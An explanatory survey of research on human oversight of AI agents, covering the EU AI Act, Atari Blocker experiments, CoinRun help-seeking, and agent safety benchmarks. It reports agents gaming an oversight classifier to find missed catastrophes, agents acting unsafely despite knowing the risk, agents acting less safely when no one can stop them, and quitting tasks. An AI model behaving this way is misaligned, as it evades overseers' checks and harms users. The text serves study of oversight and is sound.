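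The Act covers only some agents. A system that screens job applicants is likely to count as high-risk, while one that moves office files probably doesn't. If a screening agent asked a recruiter to approve 300 rejections in ten seconds, a stop button alone wouldn't make her oversight effective, because she could hardly interpret the output or notice a problem in that time.

Sterz and colleagues point out that the list in Article 14 mixes precise items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limitations. The list also doesn't mention understanding the system's input. This omission is serious for approval requests because an overseer often needs to see the evidence behind a proposal to judge it. Courts will probably have to decide what counts as effective oversight.

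A law that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Baum and colleagues argue that writing an agent's instructions in advance and inspecting its work afterwards could help satisfy Article 14, and that writing them may be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26. But a deployer who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can become its provider under Article 25, with a provider's duties. Baum and colleagues say it is still unclear whether writing such instructions would count as a substantial modification. If it did, a company could take on more legal duties by specifying carefully when its agent must ask.

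## Do agents ask when they should?

An overseer can only answer questions that the agent asks. The theorems about asking for help assume that the agent can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. In experiments, however, trained game-playing agents and language models often ask too late or not at all, even when they can describe the danger if asked about it.

### Early work: a person watches everything

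The early experiments didn't rely on the agent to ask. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn three Atari games and blocked its worst mistakes. The researchers chose one "catastrophe" for each game: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

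For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched the agent play a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the researcher's decisions. The Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed.

Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the researcher and then the Blocker supervised them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that had previously been rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

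Agents that lost points for catastrophes but were not prevented from causing them never stopped completely. In Pong, the reason seems to have been forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten as it continued to learn. Later training can also erase an overseer's answers if an agent stores them only by adjusting a neural network.

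Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets a player repeat the first level, where points are easier to collect. The agent could therefore score more by finding deaths that the Blocker would miss. After 16 million frames it found one, by waiting for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, 50 times lower than without supervision.

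The other difficulty was the person's time, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes the Blocker needs to see.

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempt × 120 attempts), because the agent was new to the game and attempted them often. Once it had learned to avoid them, it made only one attempt in about 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A person therefore has to watch a fairly safe agent for much longer than a reckless one to learn what its mistakes look like.

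Two methods from 2019 were designed to make better use of the person's attention. In Frye and Feige's Parenting method, a human "parent" guided an agent through small grid worlds, and the agent could eventually outperform the parent. The method assumes the parent already understands the dangers. ReQueST, by Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, asks a person to score hypothetical behaviour generated by a learned model of the world, so the agent doesn't have to visit a dangerous state for the person to label it. It can ask only about dangers the model can generate, and its tests used simulated people.

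More recent robotics work automates more of the supervisor's job. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control, with a person available as a backup.

Saunders and colleagues also suggested letting the person take breaks while the agent is far from danger. They warned that a program that decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Later experiments tested how well an agent can decide this.

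### The coin that moved

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) put the coin somewhere else. The agent often jumped over it, because it had learned to reach the right-hand wall, not to collect coins. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent skilfully pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

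At any step, the agent could ask an expert what to do. The expert was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places. Trinh and colleagues compared several rules for when to ask, running each experiment on 1,000 levels.

The simplest rules were based on the agent's confidence. Under one, the agent asked whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. All five rules of this kind did better than never asking, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked too late, at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

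The researchers then tried a *novelty detector*, a program that learns what ordinary inputs look like and scores how much a new one differs from them. The detector barely improved on the confidence rules when it was given the raw screen, but it improved more when it was given the agent's internal description of the screen.

An agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step, clearly outperformed the confidence rules and roughly matched the detectors. Asking at random helps because some of the questions come before the agent has gone past the coin.

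To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on levels with moved coins. A designer couldn't normally do this, because she wouldn't know in advance what was going to change. Both rules did far better than any of the others, but they asked in different places:

| What the rule could see | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
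| the screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| the agent's internal description | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% |

The rule that used the screen as input asked about the coin. The other rule asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, but didn't respond to the coin itself. The agent's internal description probably left the coin out because running to the right had always been enough. An agent can't be unsure about something it doesn't represent, which is also why the robot with no feature for the cat couldn't ask whether the cat might get out.

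### Why a timer can beat a novelty detector

Czempin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with one important change, which Plaut describes. When the agent asks for help, the expert takes over for the rest of the level, so the natural comparison is to choose randomly at the start of each level whether the expert plays it.

Two simple rules did best. One hands over control when the probability of the agent's most likely action drops below a threshold, and the other hands over with a small fixed probability at every step. The established novelty detectors, and a method that looks for disagreement among several networks, did no better than choosing levels at random. The differences were modest, with average returns between about 8.2 and 9.6 (the coin is worth 10) across asking rates from never to always. Plaut calls the success moderate at best.

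The confidence rule did worse than asking at random in 2024 but did well in 2026. The change to the handover probably explains part of the difference. Advice about one step does little to help an agent that is already at the wrong wall, but an expert who takes over there can go back for the coin.

The fixed probability works like a rough timer. If the agent hands over with probability 1% at each step, it has about a 40% chance of having done so after 50 steps and over 99% after 500. So the agent usually completes a level itself if it can finish quickly, and the expert takes over when it gets stuck.

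That is useful only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. With the same 1% rule, a coffee robot ten steps from knocking over a vase would have less than a 10% chance of asking in time. Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. If a rule still worked in that version, that would be much better evidence that an agent can ask before causing irreparable harm.

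Many agents also have no chance to practise with their overseer. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this case. The agent trains without an expert, then has to decide when to hand over control to one in a changed environment.

### Can a language model tell when it is unsure?

A language model has far broader experience than a CoinRun agent, and it assigns probabilities to its possible answers. Plaut and two colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets to test whether these probabilities contain any information about a model's uncertainty.

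Models adapted for conversation were poorly calibrated. For example, answers to which they gave a 90% probability weren't right 90% of the time. More capable models were no better calibrated. But answers with higher probabilities were more likely to be right, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models.

A model might give a probability of 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. These probabilities are badly off, but a rule that asks for help below 0.85 would still catch every wrong answer and no correct ones. A designer could therefore use the probabilities to decide which cases are most worth asking about. To calculate how much a human's answer is worth, though, she would need the actual chance of harm, so she would first have to compare the probabilities with how often the model turned out to be wrong.

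Choosing between four answers is also much simpler than carrying out a task with real tools. In a longer task, the agent has to notice that there is a question to ask.

### Knowing, noticing and stopping

A language model will answer yes if asked whether it is dangerous to delete every file on a computer. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use this knowledge when they act. The tests ran in ToolEmu, an environment in which one language model simulates the tools that another uses, so a mistake can't lose real money or delete real files.

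They collected 328 records of agents doing something risky and turned each one into three tests:

- **Knowledge.** The model reads a short summary, such as "the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important", and says whether that was risky.
- **Identification.** The model reads the full record, with every instruction, action and result, and answers the same question.
- **Execution.** The model takes over just before the risky action and decides what to do next. It passes only if a separate model gives its behaviour the highest safety score.

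| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |

On average, the nine models passed 78.2% of the identification tests but only 13.3% of the execution tests. The gap was no smaller for more capable models or for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers.

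Every record in the tests was risky, so a model that answered "risky" to everything would score 100% on the first two tests. The tests came from situations in which agents had already behaved badly, so an execution score of 13.3% doesn't mean agents act unsafely 87% of the time in ordinary work. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

Comparing the tests is still informative because all three come from the same records. A model judging an action only has to look for risk, while a model carrying out a task has to check for risk without being prompted, under instructions that are mostly about finishing. Tang and colleagues suspect that developers have trained models to be safe mainly in conversation and much less as agents.

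When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the agent's instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's execution score improved from 18.3% to 55.2%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6% to 69.2%. Llama 3.1 70B reached only 16.5% with the guidelines.

### Giving the agent permission to quit

An agent might continue a task only because nobody has told it that it may stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on ToolEmu's 144 tasks. The tasks involve things like bank accounts, medical records and smart locks, and their instructions leave out important information. In one, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without specifying which Alice Smith.

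Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting. The second explicitly allowed the agent to quit at any time. The strictest required it to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Merely mentioning the option raised the average safety score by 0.17. The strict instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that only explicit instructions overcome. The averages conceal large differences between models:

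| Model | Safety, ordinary → strict | Helpfulness, ordinary → strict | Tasks quit under strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and lost almost no helpfulness, but its helpfulness was low to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues think the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

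GPT-5 was almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet and quit about a sixth as often. Even under the ordinary instructions, it was safer than all but two of the other models were under the strict ones. How often an agent quits is therefore a poor measure of its safety, even though models that quit more tended to improve more. An agent that can work out a careful way to do the task has less need to quit.

Quitting also isn't quite the same as asking. The agent ends the task with an explanation, which may contain a question, such as which Alice Smith the user meant. But the test ends before anyone answers, so the scores don't show whether the agent would have used the answer well.

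Plaut, who worked on the study, points out that it doesn't separate the effect of quitting from the effect of telling an agent to be careful. Tang and colleagues' safety guidelines also produced large gains, which suggests that a general reminder to be careful accounts for much of the improvement. All 144 tasks in the quitting study were designed to be risky, so it doesn't measure how many harmless tasks the agents would abandon.

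### What agents do at the moment of decision

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where the agent should go ahead, because an agent that refuses everything looks safe if all the test cases are dangerous. The researchers started with 157 records of agents using tools, stopped each one at a critical point, and had a model write the agent's next thought and action. They changed details of the records to produce 1,249 cases, which they gave to 20 models.

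Some of the cases have a *safe path*, a way for the agent to do what the user asked without causing the harm in question. For example, a smart-home agent told to switch off whatever isn't needed overnight can leave the refrigerator and the security camera on. If the user tells it to switch off everything, there is no safe path, and the agent has to ask, suggest something else or refuse.

| Models | Unsafe actions with a safe path | Unsafe actions without one |
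|---|---|---|
| most capable | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| other general-purpose open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe path. They were better at finding a safe way to carry out an instruction than at recognising that they shouldn't carry it out. This is the reverse of what we want from an agent that is supposed to ask before taking risks, because a person most needs to hear from it when there is no safe path.

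Shang and colleagues scored the agent's thought and its action separately. For the thought, they recorded whether the agent missed the risk, mentioned it neutrally, treated it as a reason for concern, or spelled out what could happen. They sorted actions into six types: doing what the user asked, asking for missing information, asking for confirmation, looking something up, proposing an alternative, and refusing.

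Agents that spelled out the danger usually behaved more safely, but not always. Even when Llama 3.1 8B described the likely consequences, about half of its actions were still unsafe. Unsafe actions most commonly occurred when the agent did what the user asked without mentioning any risk.

When the most capable models intervened, they mostly proposed an alternative, doing so in 27% to 31% of the cases without a safe path. This is often as good as asking a question, since the user can still insist on the original action. But an agent that only offers safer alternatives never asks whether the user accepts the risk, so it will not find out which risks the user is willing to take.

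Asking a question doesn't make an agent safe. Refusals were always safe in these tests and alternatives generally were, but the other types of action, including questions, could be unsafe. For example, a user might want to shut down a computer that is running an intensive-care monitor. An agent that asks what time to schedule the shutdown gets a missing detail but doesn't find out whether the shutdown would endanger a patient.

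Looking things up was another mixed case. When there was no safe path, most of the unsafe actions by the most capable models were either looking things up or simply doing the task.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each action was safe. In a validation exercise, a similar panel of five agreed with human judgements in 66 of 84 cases, or 79%. The test also covers only the agent's next step, so it doesn't show whether an agent that started badly would have stopped to ask a moment later. But the gap between cases with and without a safe path is so large that these problems probably don't explain it.

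### When the user has agreed in advance

Agents that write code or operate a computer often ask for permission before they run a command. Users can find this tiresome, and many of these agents let them approve a whole class of commands in advance. The agent then runs those commands without asking again.

Shang and colleagues came close to testing this when they varied whether a person or a confirmation step could catch an agent's mistake before it took effect. In 86 cases where an agent had originally acted safely, removing this oversight led it to act unsafely in 45 (52%). Making an action affect more people did the same in only 14 of 78 cases (18%).

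Some of this may not be a change in the agent's behaviour, because the same action can be safe when a confirmation step would catch a mistake and unsafe without that step. But behaviour did change in one reported case. Models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had authorised it in advance and was no longer available, even though the data were just as sensitive.

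The user's permission gives the agents some defense, but it is weak evidence that the user would accept things they hadn't seen when they gave it, such as a recipient or a file that turned up later. The same was true of the office manager's approval of the thirty-step plan. An agent should be more careful when nobody can stop it, because its own check is then the last one. In these tests, agents were often less safe in that situation.

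### What can replace a permission prompt?

Having a model check an agent's actions can partly replace a prompt. In Tang and colleagues' system, the agent proposes an action, and another copy of the same model checks it for risky steps that the user hasn't confirmed. If the checker finds one, it explains the problem and the agent tries again. An added step rewrites the situation as a short, general description before the check, because the models had been much better at judging summaries than full records.

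On average, the eight models handled 14% of risky situations safely with ordinary instructions, 45% with safety guidelines and 69% with the checker. One round of checking gave most of the benefit. Most of the models were about as helpful with the checker as with the guidelines alone, and GPT-4o mini was noticeably more helpful.

The checker uses the model's existing knowledge by prompting it about the risk separately from the task. It also misses risks that the model can't recognize, and about three in ten risky situations still went wrong. A designer could have the checker send doubtful actions to the user instead of back to the agent, which would make it a rule for when to ask.

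How well that worked would depend on how often it stopped harmless actions, which a test of only risky situations can't measure. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and a checker flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it would flag 9 harmful ones and about 200 harmless ones. The user would be asked about roughly 209 actions instead of 10,000, but about 96% of those would be harmless.

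This makes it hard to judge an overseer by how often she approves requests. Someone who approves 96% of them may be reading each one carefully and refusing only the nine that should be refused, but her record would look nearly the same as that of someone who approves everything and so provides no safeguard. A developer could tell them apart by adding a few requests that should be refused to a test environment and counting how many each person catches.
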